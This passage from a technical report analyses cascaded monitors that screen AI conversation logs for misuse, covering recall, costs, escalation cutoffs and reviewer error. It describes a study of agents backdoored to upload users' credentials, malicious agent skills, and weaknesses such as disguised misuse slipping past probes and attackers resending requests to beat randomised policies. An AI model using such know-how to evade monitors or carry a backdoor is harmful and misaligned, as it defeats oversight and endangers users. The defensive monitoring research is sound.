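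Serial testing makes positive results more trustworthy, and parallel testing does the same for negative results. A cascade is serial, so its recall can't exceed the screen's. But a company can raise that limit by building the screen from several classifiers in parallel and escalating a conversation if any of them flags it, as OpenAI does. The next table assumes that each classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and that they err independently.

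| Screen | Screen recall | Harmless conversations escalated a day | End-to-end recall with the 80% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90% | 100,000 | 72% |
| Either of two | 99% | 199,000 | 79.2% |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 297,000 | 79.9% |

The second classifier brings in about seven more dangerous conversations a day, but the reviewer has to read 99,000 more harmless ones to find them. The third brings in less than one more and adds nearly as much reading. By then, almost all the remaining misses are dangerous conversations that the reviewer read but didn't flag.

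Assuming that the two classifiers err independently is again optimistic. If both miss the same ten dangerous conversations, running them in parallel leaves recall at 90% and may still double the reading. The company could instead use a single classifier with a lower cutoff. With the bell-shaped score distributions assumed earlier, letting that classifier escalate 199,000 harmless conversations would raise its recall from 90% to about 94%. Adding a second classifier is therefore better only if it catches more than four of the ten dangerous conversations that the first one misses. A classifier trained on the same examples with a different random seed may well not catch that many. One that uses other information, such as the account's history, is more likely to. Classifiers for different subjects don't catch each other's misses, since a cybersecurity classifier will not flag a question about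 toxins that the biology classifier missed.

### Rare targets and human reviewers

A human reviewer's recall depends on how often they see something dangerous, although the calculations so far treat it as fixed. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search displays for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

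Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months, so that cancers made up only about 1% of what they read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six then found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one found each of the other eight.

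The radiologists in the session also knew that no patient's treatment depended on them, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two conditions. As Evans and colleagues argue, this knowledge should have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers. They also wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy images, against 20% in the other condition. This difference could be due to chance, but it fits the usual explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people demand more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changes. A leading theory holds that they also give up the search sooner.

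This is a reason to prefer a cascade when the reviewer is human. In the example, the screen raises prevalence from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,100, so a person reading its output should miss a smaller share of the dangerous cases they read than a person reading everything. The calculation of the screen's losses leaves out this benefit. But dangerous cases at one in 1,100 are still far rarer than the cancers in the hospital. If a language model reviews the screen's output first and people see only what it flags, about 42% of their cases are dangerous, which is close to the prevalence in the session where the radiologists did well.

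It also means that a test set can overstate a human reviewer's recall. If a company's reviewers resemble the radiologists, their recall might be 88% on a test set in which half the conversations are dangerous, but 70% at work. Behind a screen with 90% recall and independent errors, end-to-end recall would then be 63%, not the 79% implied by the test. That gap of 16 percentage points is larger than the whole range that overlapping misses could produce in the first example.

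Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of trials with many targets, in which people learned whether they were right, raised detection. They also increased false alarms, as one would expect if the bursts made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from non-targets. Airport security officers are also susceptible, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

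Feedback can make reviewers worse at reporting rare targets as well as better. In experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells that Caruso and colleagues describe, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when the experimenters told them whether their answers were right. A long run of correct "nothing here" answers apparently teaches people to expect nothing. Company investigators may get less feedback than people in a laboratory, but that may not protect them, since radiologists also seldom learn immediately whether they were right.

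A language model may not show this effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, which has no obvious counterpart in a model that processes every conversation in the same way. The more common explanation is that people grow reluctant to report targets as they learn how rare targets are. A model that starts afresh with each conversation can't learn this from earlier ones, but it could still pick it up if the company tells it in its instructions that nearly all conversations are harmless, or puts dozens of conversations in one prompt to save money.

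### Rerankers that get worse with more to read

Automatic reviewers also have trouble with large numbers of irrelevant items. In *Drowning in Documents*, Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) combined three retrievers with several commercial and open rerankers on eight document collections, and let the rerankers score up to several thousand documents per query. They measured the share of relevant documents in the final top ten. On the academic collections, reranking beat the retriever's own ordering at some depth (number of documents reranked) in 85% of combinations. But in 53% of all combinations, the reranker helped at some depth and did worse than the retriever alone at the greatest depth. On collections from businesses, the figures were 89% and 44%.

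In one bizarre error, a reranker given a query about blood lactate in Gabonese children ranked a text about a combined sink and dishwasher fourth and the relevant study 34th. The retriever had ranked the dishwasher text 4,616th. Jacob and colleagues call such errors "phantom hits" and suspect that the rerankers saw too few irrelevant documents in training. For one published pair of models, the developers trained the retriever with 16,384 randomly chosen irrelevant documents at a time and the reranker with four.

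In a misuse cascade, phantom hits would mostly cause false alarms rather than misses. Jacob and colleagues' recall fell because it counted only the top ten documents, so an irrelevant document with a high score could push out a relevant one. A reviewer that flags every conversation above a fixed score has no such limit, and reading more harmless conversations doesn't change the score of a dangerous one. Recall would fall only if investigators read the reviewer's flags from the highest score down and ran out of time. The finding also suggests that a screen can help a reviewer by keeping strange but harmless material away from it, which may partly explain why Anthropic has seen a cascade slightly outperform its own strong classifier used alone.

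Later work suggests that the decline is mainly a weakness of small rerankers. In *BRIGHT+* (2025), a lightweight model did worse with 100 candidates than with ten, and worse than no reranking. *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (Huo, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested older, specialised rerankers on 1,000 web queries. It found that the best number of candidates to rerank varies from query to query, and that exceeding it can leave the results worse than the initial ranking. Choosing the best number for each query with hindsight improved the results by more than 7% while cutting the average number reranked to a fifth.

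Large language models have mostly done better as the number of documents grows. Jacob and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare documents in overlapping groups of 20, and its results kept improving up to 1,000 documents, the most they tried. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking score rose steadily from 33 to 40 as the number of candidates increased from ten to 100. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports that gains levelled off or reversed after 30 to 40 documents, possibly because its reranker received all of them in one long prompt. That possibility is another reason to give a reviewer one conversation at a time.

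How much a reviewer adds also depends on the screen. Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?*, kept the reranker the same and changed only the retriever. On one set of web queries, reranking added 0.197 to the ranking score (on a scale from 0 to 1) after the word-matching formula BM25, but only 0.013 after a stronger embedding model. On a collection of scientific claims, reranking the stronger model's results made them slightly worse. A misuse reviewer is unlikely to become unnecessary, because even a good screen leaves it about 1,100 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. But the amount a reviewer improves a weak screen is weak evidence of how much it will improve a strong one.

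### When the reviewer overrules a correct screen

A weak reviewer can also dismiss dangerous activity that the screen has flagged. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents with a hidden flaw. When the system date was in 2026, the agents did their normal work but also ran a command that uploaded the user's passwords or other credentials. To catch this, they built a cascade that checks each command before it runs. The screen is a small classifier that takes about four milliseconds, and the reviewer is a language model that checks whether the user's request in the conversation justifies the command.

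They tested it on 10,007 commands. The screen alone caught every malicious command but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones.

| Reviewer | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (screen alone) | 100% | 16.35% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% |

The smallest reviewer, Qwen3.5-0.8B, cleared two malicious commands that the screen had flagged. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a reviewer that is too small can make detection worse than having no reviewer. In a serial test, any imperfect reviewer makes detection worse. If no better reviewer were available, removing over 95% of the false alarms would be well worth two misses.

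Every malicious command in the test was the same. The reviewer recognised it in nearly every conversation but cleared it in two, so its verdict depended on the surrounding text or on chance. The test can't show how any of these reviewers, including those with perfect scores, would handle a variety of attacks. When the researchers also escalated commands that the screen had marked only as a "warning", the 2B model caught no more attacks, because it was already catching them all, and its false positive rate rose from 1.73% to 4.45%.

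A company could limit this kind of loss by sending the screen's highest-scoring flags to a person whatever the reviewer decides. This amounts to parallel testing at the top of the ranking and serial testing below it. Pallakonda and colleagues take a similar precaution by having the software block a command if it can't parse the reviewer's answer.

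## How much to send to the reviewer

Lowering the screen's cutoff sends the reviewer more dangerous conversations, along with many more harmless ones. By the formula given earlier, a cascade costs *s* + *f* × *c* per conversation, where *s* is the cost of the screen, *c* is the cost of a review and *f* is the share escalated, nearly all of it harmless. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors that detect AI agents going against their instructions, the screen is a set of fixed text patterns that cost practically nothing to run, and the reviewer is a small language model that costs $0.0003 per agent step. The screen escalated 25.8% of steps, which cut the cost by 74.2% compared with full review. The saving stayed at 74–75% whatever the share of misbehaving agents. A company can therefore predict its review bill without knowing how much misuse there is, but it has to put a value on what the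 reviewer finds to decide whether the bill is worth paying.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a conversation has a chance *q* of being dangerous, the reviewer recognises a dangerous conversation with probability *r*, and each catch is worth *V*. A review then brings in *q* × *r* × *V* on average, and the screen should escalate the conversation if that exceeds the cost of the review:

*q* × *r* × *V* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / (*r* × *V*)

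If the reviewer is perfect (*r* = 1), a review costs $0.05 and a catch is worth $1,000, the cutoff for sending a conversation to review is a 1 in 20,000 chance that it is dangerous. That is five times the prevalence in the worked example, so a conversation picked at random is not worth reviewing, because the review would cost five cents and return one cent on average. If the reviewer's recall is 80%, the cutoff rises to 1 in 16,000.

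The rule applies to each conversation separately, so the cutoff should depend on the least suspicious conversation the screen escalates, not on the average. In the worked example, under the bell-shaped score distributions assumed earlier, that conversation has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being dangerous, compared with an average of about 1 in 1,100 for all escalated conversations. The company should therefore lower its cutoff only slightly, so that it escalates 122,000 harmless conversations a day instead of 100,000. This raises screen recall from 90% to 91%.

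The value of a catch makes far more difference. Catching spam or petty fraud might be worth $1,000. If stopping someone from getting help with a biological weapon is worth $1 million, the cutoff falls to 1 in 20 million, and the same screen should escalate 37% of all traffic, which would cost about $184,000 a day. Nobody can measure *V* precisely, but every cutoff implies some value for it. If a review costs five cents, a company that drops conversations with a 1 in 15,000 chance of being dangerous is acting as if a catch were worth less than about $750.

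False alarms add to the cost of a review. If each one takes an investigator five minutes, at a cost of $5, and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, each review costs half a cent more on average, and the cutoff rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 18,000. The correction is small, but it grows in proportion to the reviewer's false positive rate.

To apply the rule, a company needs the actual chance that a conversation is dangerous, and a screen's score is rarely the same as that chance. Developers often train screens on roughly equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples. A well-calibrated score of 0.5 on such data means that the conversation is no more suspicious than average, so its chance of being dangerous in real traffic is 1 in 100,000. The cutoff of 1 in 20,000 is five times that chance, which corresponds to a score of 5/6, or about 0.83. The company needs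 to know the prevalence of misuse to make this conversion. If misuse is ten times as common as the company believes, its cutoff is much too high.

A company with a fixed review budget can send the *k* highest-scoring conversations to the reviewer without any of these estimates, but it won't know whether the next conversation would have been worth reading. If every catch has the same value, the fixed budget and the cutoff rule rank conversations in the same order and differ only in how many they send. If misuse becomes ten times as common, the cutoff rule escalates about 535,000 harmless conversations a day and keeps 977 of the 1,000 dangerous ones, while the fixed budget keeps about 900. A tenfold fall in the price of a review would move the cutoff to the same point.

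### Why the last few points of recall cost so much

The next table shows what each gain in screen recall costs in the worked example, at $0.05 a review. The last column is the extra cost of each step divided by the number of extra dangerous conversations that reach the reviewer.

| Screen recall | Harmless conversations escalated a day | Cost of review a day | Cost per extra dangerous conversation |
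|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | $5,000 | $56 |
| 95% | 248,000 | $12,400 | $1,480 |
| 99% | 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $9,400 |
| 99.9% | 3,020,000 | $151,000 | $112,000 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the most common measure of a screen's quality, barely reflects this. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect screen. The screen in the table has an AUROC of about 0.995. If one dangerous item in 100 looked exactly like an ordinary harmless one, AUROC would fall by only about 0.005, but the screen would have to escalate a large part of all traffic to catch those items.

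Real screens can be worse than the bell curves suggest. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on "skills", files of instructions that people publish for AI agents to load. A malicious skill might tell the agent to steal passwords. The test set had 1,500 malicious skills, built differently from those in training, and 447 harmless ones. One baseline, a fine-tuned language classifier called ModernBERT-large, had an AUROC of 0.990. It flagged 3.2% of the harmless skills at 95.6% recall but 30.4% at 99% recall, so raising recall by 3.4 points multiplied the false positives by more than nine. Bell curves that match the 3.2% figure would predict only 11% at 99% recall.

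The 30.4% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 21% to 51%, because the cutoff for 99% recall depends on the roughly 15 malicious skills with the lowest scores. Some of the hardest skills to catch have no evidence of malice in their text, possibly because the harmful part is in code elsewhere in the package. Lowering the cutoff enough to catch them means escalating almost at random. Giving the screen more of each package to read may be more efficient. A version of Huang and colleagues' classifier trained on whole packages reached 99% recall while flagging 0.33% of harmless ones, although on an easier test in which every package came from a source it had seen in training.

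On a second dataset, of skills from three sources absent from training, the baseline had to flag 74.7% of harmless skills to reach 99% recall. Its AUROC was only 0.769, so in this case AUROC did reveal the problem. Most of the trouble came from unfamiliar harmless skills. Huang and colleagues' own classifier flagged 8–11% of harmless skills from familiar sources and, at the same cutoffs, 56–64% of those from new sources. In one synthetic collection it flagged all 90 harmless skills, which differed from the malicious ones only in their commands, such as checking free disk space instead of deleting files. An AI company's review costs might jump in the same way when it gains customers in a new profession, even if misuse stays the same.

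Another reason a language model asked for a probability makes a poor high-recall screen is that it gives many skills the same score. The models in these tests gave only 13 to 60 distinct probabilities across the whole test set. The strictest cutoff at which GPT-5.5 reached 99% recall also flagged 91% of harmless skills, even though its AUROC was 0.950.

A company can also pay for higher screen recall and gain little, because the reviewer misses most of the added malicious items. With Huang and colleagues' classifier as the screen, set for 99% recall, and GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, end-to-end recall was 71.8%. GPT-5.5 alone had 72.1%, so nearly all the misses were the reviewer's. Their classifier missed 42 malicious skills in all five training runs at its ordinary cutoff, and GPT-5.5 recognised only nine of them. A company that lowered its cutoff far enough to escalate all 42 would pay for the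 extra reviews and catch only those nine. The *r* in the cutoff rule should therefore be the reviewer's recall on items near the cutoff, which may be far below its average recall. With *r* at nine in 42, the cutoff in the dollar example rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 4,300.

### Escalating what the screen is unsure about

So far, the screen has escalated the highest-scoring conversations. A popular alternative is to escalate those with the least certain scores. The screen's result is final for the rest, including those it flags with high confidence. *StepShield*, for example, sends a step to the reviewer only if its patterns' confidence is above 0.40 and below 0.80.

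McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this rule with a probe on the model Llama-3.3-70B. The probe looked for "high-stakes" conversations, which could have serious consequences in the real world, such as requests for medical advice. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
2. The conversations whose scores are closest to the median go to a language model. The size of this group is the review budget, from 10% to 100% of the total.
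3. For these conversations, the final score is the average of the probe's score and the language model's.
4. All other conversations keep the probe's score.

McKenzie and colleagues used the median score, not 0.5, to mark the point of greatest doubt because the probe was poorly calibrated. On six test sets, the probe and reviewer together usually had a higher average AUROC than either alone with the same amount of computation. When the reviewer was a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, sending it 40% of conversations gave the same result as having it read all of them. The combination did not beat Llama-3.3-70B alone, the reviewer that needed the most computation, but came close with a fraction of the computation. They also tried escalating the conversations with the highest and the lowest scores, but escalating those with middle scores gave the most consistent results.

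These results come from test sets in which half the conversations were high-stakes. The median conversation in such a set lies near the border between the two classes, where a second opinion is most useful. In real traffic, the median conversation is harmless. In the worked example, sending the middle 10% of scores would give the reviewer a million conversations a day, with about one dangerous conversation among them every two months. The top 10% would include 99 dangerous conversations a day. McKenzie and colleagues write that they would not recommend the median rule for a deployed system, whose purpose would be to flag conversations for further checks.

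A company could instead measure uncertainty at the real prevalence. Dangerous conversations are so rare that even a very suspicious one is probably harmless. Under the bell curves, only about 11 conversations a day are more likely than not to be dangerous, and the most uncertain ones are close to that cutoff, near the top of the ranking. Escalating uncertain conversations is then almost the same as escalating the highest-scoring ones. The main difference is that the few at the very top skip the reviewer.

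Even on balanced data, if only uncertain items are escalated, the reviewer doesn't see the screen's confident mistakes. In one test conversation, a user asks how best to damage someone's car and gets advice about the tyres. A probe confidently rated the conversation low-stakes. It ranked 100th of 128 by uncertainty, so it was not among the 20% sent to the reviewer, which would have rated it high-stakes with near certainty. Escalating the highest-scoring conversations would also have missed it, because its score was low. Disguised misuse is likely to be missed in the same way.

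Escalating doubtful items has sometimes brought only small gains in other fields too. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to pick out relevant medical studies and sent the 13% it was least confident about to the larger GPT-4.1. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.552 to 0.563. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31% of 12,439 cases. This review doubled the average cost, lengthened the slowest 5% of decisions from about 0.2 seconds to over 20, and raised F1 by 0.0041. Such small gains could occur because the first stage is confident in some of its errors and doesn't escalate them, or because the reviewer is little better than the first stage.

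One response is to look for a better measure of the probe's uncertainty. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) does this for language models that produce text by refining a whole draft over many steps. It escalates a conversation if the probe is uncertain at many of those steps, instead of relying on one final score. This may reveal uncertainty that a single score hides, but a conversation that the probe confidently misclassifies at every step still won't be escalated.

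### Escalating where the reviewer would help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, changed what the screen tries to predict. The car conversation is their example. They point out that uncertainty about an item is a poor reason to pay for a review if the reviewer would get that item wrong as well. For each item, they define the delegation value as

*v* = (probability the reviewer gives to the correct answer) − (probability the screen gives to the correct answer)

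If *v* is positive, replacing the screen's score with the reviewer's improves the verdict. Calculating *v* requires the correct answer, which is unknown for a new conversation. Pona and colleagues therefore ran both stages on labelled examples, calculated *v* for each, and trained a second probe to predict it from the same activations the first probe uses. A conversation goes to the reviewer if its predicted value exceeds a cutoff, which they chose on separate data so that the share sent to the reviewer stays within the budget with 90% confidence.

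They tested this on four of McKenzie and colleagues' balanced datasets. With a strong reviewer (Gemma-3-27B) and a budget of 35%, AUROC was 4.0 percentage points higher than with the median rule, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher. The second probe escalated the car conversation and kept back a routine report on a wrist scan, which the median rule had sent to the reviewer. The first probe had correctly rated the report low-stakes, and the reviewer would have changed that rating to high-stakes. The second probe achieved these gains even though its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true values, where 1 is perfect.

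The gain in accuracy was larger with a weak reviewer, a 1-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe on average. With this reviewer, the method beat the median rule by 6.6 points of accuracy at the same budget. Even when allowed to escalate 80% of conversations, it stopped at about 35%, because further reviews made the results worse. A rule that always uses its whole budget would continue past that point. At a budget of 100%, if the reviewer's verdict replaces the probe's, such a rule is only as accurate as the weak reviewer alone, whatever order the conversations are sent in.

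It is less clear how much of this would carry over to rare misuse. The delegation value gives equal credit for clearing a harmless conversation and catching a dangerous one, and nearly all the corrections in AI logs would involve harmless conversations. A company could weight dangerous conversations by the value of a catch. This gives the cutoff rule again, but with a separate estimate of *r* for each conversation. That estimate is probably the most useful thing to take from this work. The second probe also has to learn from confident misses that the reviewer would have caught, and a company has few of those unless its reviewer reads some conversations that the screen dropped.

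Pona and colleagues' method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy instead of a maximum budget. That guarantee would be worthless for AI logs, because if one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. Guaranteeing recall requires different methods and many more dangerous examples.

### Google's two cutoffs

Google has used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its deployed Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes, including a policy with two cutoffs. The system treats a prompt as harmless if it scores at or below the lower cutoff and as an attack if it scores at or above the upper one. A language model classifies prompts that score in between.

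They judged each policy by a weighted average of its error rates on several test sets. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 5 for missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, not to individual prompts, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. The worked example has 10 million harmless conversations and 100 dangerous ones. With one test set of ordinary traffic and one of attacks in those numbers, weights of 50 and 5 would make one missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

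To find the best pairs of cutoffs, Kramár and colleagues start from a policy that sends every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from the two ends of the ranking, where it is most confident, always choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. This gives a curve of the lowest error available for each share of prompts sent to the language model. A company can reach points between two neighbouring policies by choosing between them at random for each prompt, but an attacker could then resend the same request until the random choice let it through. The policy with the lowest error never needs this randomness.

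The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that costs over 10,000 times as much to run, had a weighted error of 2.04%. Combining the two gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when Flash read about 8% of the prompts (about 3% according to an appendix). Sending it more prompts than that increased the total error.

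Most points on the curve have overlapping error bars, so the exact position of the minimum is uncertain. There is still reason to expect a minimum, because Flash's verdict replaces the probe's, and the more of the probe's confident verdicts Flash replaces, the more correct ones it overturns. Flash was better overall but worse at some things. It missed 8.7% of attacks disguised with known tricks, compared with 2.4% for the probe, and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless cybersecurity questions, compared with 6.7%. It did better on attacks that built up over several messages, missing 13.5% of them, compared with 26.3% for the probe.

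The weights also affect which of the two is better. Kramár and colleagues had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With those weights, a probe of the same design had an error of 0.88% and Flash had 1.32%, so the screen did better than the reviewer. The probe used a higher cutoff, at which it missed 70% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 42% at the lower cutoff. They changed the weights because misses had become so frequent.

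In a cascade that requires both the screen and the reviewer to flag a conversation, sending the reviewer more conversations can't lose a catch, because the reviewer still sees everything it saw before. But it can raise the total error by adding false alarms. In the worked example, raising screen recall from 90% to 99% sends the reviewer 900,000 more harmless conversations a day. If the reviewer's recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, it finds about eight more dangerous conversations and raises 900 more false alarms. If one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, the extra catches clearly outweigh the extra false alarms. A company that interrupts a paying customer with every false alarm may give false alarms more weight and decide against the change.

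### One phase or two in legal review

Lawyers faced a related question before AI companies did, because each side in a large lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones. They use classifiers that learn from their decisions. In a one-phase review, lawyers keep reading the highest-ranked documents until they have found enough relevant ones, and each decision improves the ranking. In a two-phase review, they first label documents to train the classifier and then fix a cutoff, and the second phase covers only the documents above it. This second phase works like the cascades in this report.

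The choice depends on the cost of reading a document in each phase, a factor that *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes as neglected. A separate second phase saves money when reviewing a document there costs less than labelling one for training. Reviewing is often cheaper because each training label affects the handling of many other documents, so some firms have senior lawyers do the labelling. In an extreme example, the US Department of Justice ordered a review in which nobody checked the second-phase documents for relevance. The remaining cost was mainly a bulk check for confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients.

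If both kinds of review cost the same, a second phase usually doesn't reduce the total cost. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calculated the total cost of finding 80% of the relevant documents, adding an ideal second phase wherever the first stopped too early. The cost was lowest when the first phase continued until no second was needed, and this was typical when all reviews cost the same.

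For example, suppose reviewers in a one-phase review have to read 10,000 documents to find enough relevant ones. In a two-phase review, they label only 2,000, but the classifier learns less, so they have to read another 12,000 in the second phase. If reading a document in the second phase costs as much as labeling one for training, the two-phase review costs 40% more. If it costs a quarter as much, the two-phase review costs half as much as the one-phase review. The two reviews cost the same when reading a document in the second phase costs two-thirds as much as labeling one.

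In AI logs the prices are much further apart. A specialist who spends five minutes labelling a conversation about pathogens may cost $5 or more, at least 100 times the $0.05 assumed for a language model's review. The labels also stay useful longer than in a lawsuit, where they have little use once the case ends. Buying 20,000 labels at $5 each would cost $100,000, the same as 20 days of review in the worked example. The screen can keep using those labels until its traffic has changed too much for the old examples to be a good guide.

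## Recall losses measured in AI monitoring systems

The worked example assumes a screen that keeps 90% of the dangerous conversations and escalates 1% of the harmless ones. AI developers have published few measurements to compare with these figures, because measuring what a screen misses requires the full review that the screen was meant to avoid. Researchers at Anthropic did such a review once, on a small sample.

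### A screen compared with its own reviewer

Sharma and colleagues ran both stages of their cascade on the same 5,000 conversations, looking for ones in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The screen, Claude Haiku 4.5, escalated 21.6% of them and dropped the rest. It dropped 11.7% of the conversations in which the reviewer, Claude Opus 4.5, found a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three distortions, so its recall was 88.3%. It dropped a larger share of the mild cases than of the moderate and severe ones.

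Opus also rated four factors that make such harm more likely, including a user's vulnerability or attachment to the model. The screen dropped 9.0% of the conversations with a moderate or severe factor, and 12.1% of those with a distortion, a factor or both. The combined figure can be higher than the other two only if the screen dropped less than 9% of the conversations that had both, so conversations with only one kind of warning sign were more likely to be dropped than those with both.

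This screen is much weaker than the one in the worked example. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, it would have to escalate more than half of all conversations to reach 99% recall. It is probably weaker partly because "might distort the user's values" is a vaguer category than help with a pathogen.

The 11.7% measures disagreement with Opus, which also makes mistakes. Its ratings usually fall within one level of a person's, but they matched exactly in only 74% of 350 comparisons (50 conversations, each rated on seven scales). A one-level difference can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and so into the group used to calculate the screen's recall.

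These mistakes can make the screen look worse or better than it is. Suppose Opus rates 100 conversations moderate or severe, and the screen drops 12 of them. If 20 of the 100 were actually mild, and eight of the 12 dropped conversations were among those 20, the screen lost only four of 80 genuine cases, or 5%. But Opus may also have rated 20 other genuine cases too low. If the screen dropped 15 of those, it lost 19 of 100 genuine cases, or 19%. Comparing the two models would give 12% either way. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer and may well miss the same cases, which would make the true loss larger than the measured loss.

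The 5,000 conversations also came from users who had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so they were not a random sample of traffic. When Sharma and colleagues later ran the screen on about 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations, it escalated 7.4%, about a third of the share it had escalated in the test. The two groups of conversations clearly differed, so the screen's recall may have differed too. The margin of error for the loss depends on how many of the 5,000 conversations Opus rated moderate or severe. If it rated 100 that way, a loss of 12% would have a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 20%.

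If the loss was the same in the main run, the most common severe problem appeared in about 0.086% of conversations, not the published 0.076%. That difference hardly matters for a study of how common a behaviour is, but losing one case in nine would matter much more to a company looking for weapons builders. The company also could not copy the test, because at a prevalence of one in 100,000, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain 0.05 dangerous ones on average.

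### Probes in front of a large classifier

Anthropic's 2025 study of cheap monitors used a test set full of dangerous prompts, which avoids the problem of rarity. Cunningham and colleagues tried several screens in front of the same reviewer, a large classifier trained to recognise requests for help with biological weapons. The best of the very cheap screens was a probe that scores each token (a word or part of a word) and keeps a running average:

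average after token *t* = 0.5 × score of token *t* + 0.5 × previous average

The prompt's final score is the highest value the running average reaches. A plain average over the whole prompt would dilute the scores of a short dangerous passage. If 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01, the plain average is below 0.03, while the running average peaks at almost 0.9. Used alone, the probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model and worse than one that used 9%.

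As screens, the probe and a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained each produced the tenfold saving mentioned earlier. Neither significantly reduced performance, and at some cutoffs the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes. A lenient screen removes many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few dangerous ones that it would have caught. Lowering the large classifier's cutoff can then catch more dangerous prompts without raising the total number of false alarms.

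Cunningham and colleagues measured "performance" as recall averaged over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving equal weight to the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10%. They averaged because recall at one very low false positive rate is a noisy measure. But the average can hide a recall ceiling. Suppose the large classifier alone catches 80% of dangerous prompts at the strict end of the range and 98% at the lenient end. A screen that keeps only 95% of dangerous prompts may make no difference at the strict end and lower recall by three points at the lenient end. The average would fall by perhaps one point, although the company could not catch more than 95% of dangerous prompts with that screen, however lenient it made the large classifier's threshold.

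Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody had tried to break these classifiers. Their testers had attacked other models without knowing about the probes. The test set included the testers' prompts only if another classifier had judged that they produced a harmful response, so it omits any successful attack that the other classifier missed. The study is good evidence that a probe can save money, but it does not give a recall figure that a company could apply to its own traffic.

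### Anthropic's cascade for weapons requests

A later study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested cascades against people trying to get past them. It compared four systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The second had a single "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt and updates its score as the response grows. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so the researchers added a screening stage before it.

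Their first screen was a language model about a third the size of the reviewer, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the screen's cutoff so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. At that cutoff, it escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula given earlier, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or 43%, of the compute needed for full review, and the screen accounts for 77% of that. Halving the share of traffic escalated would therefore save only about 12% of the cascade's compute. A screen that used less compute could save far more, so they replaced the small language model with a probe.

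Paid testers then tried to find a strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
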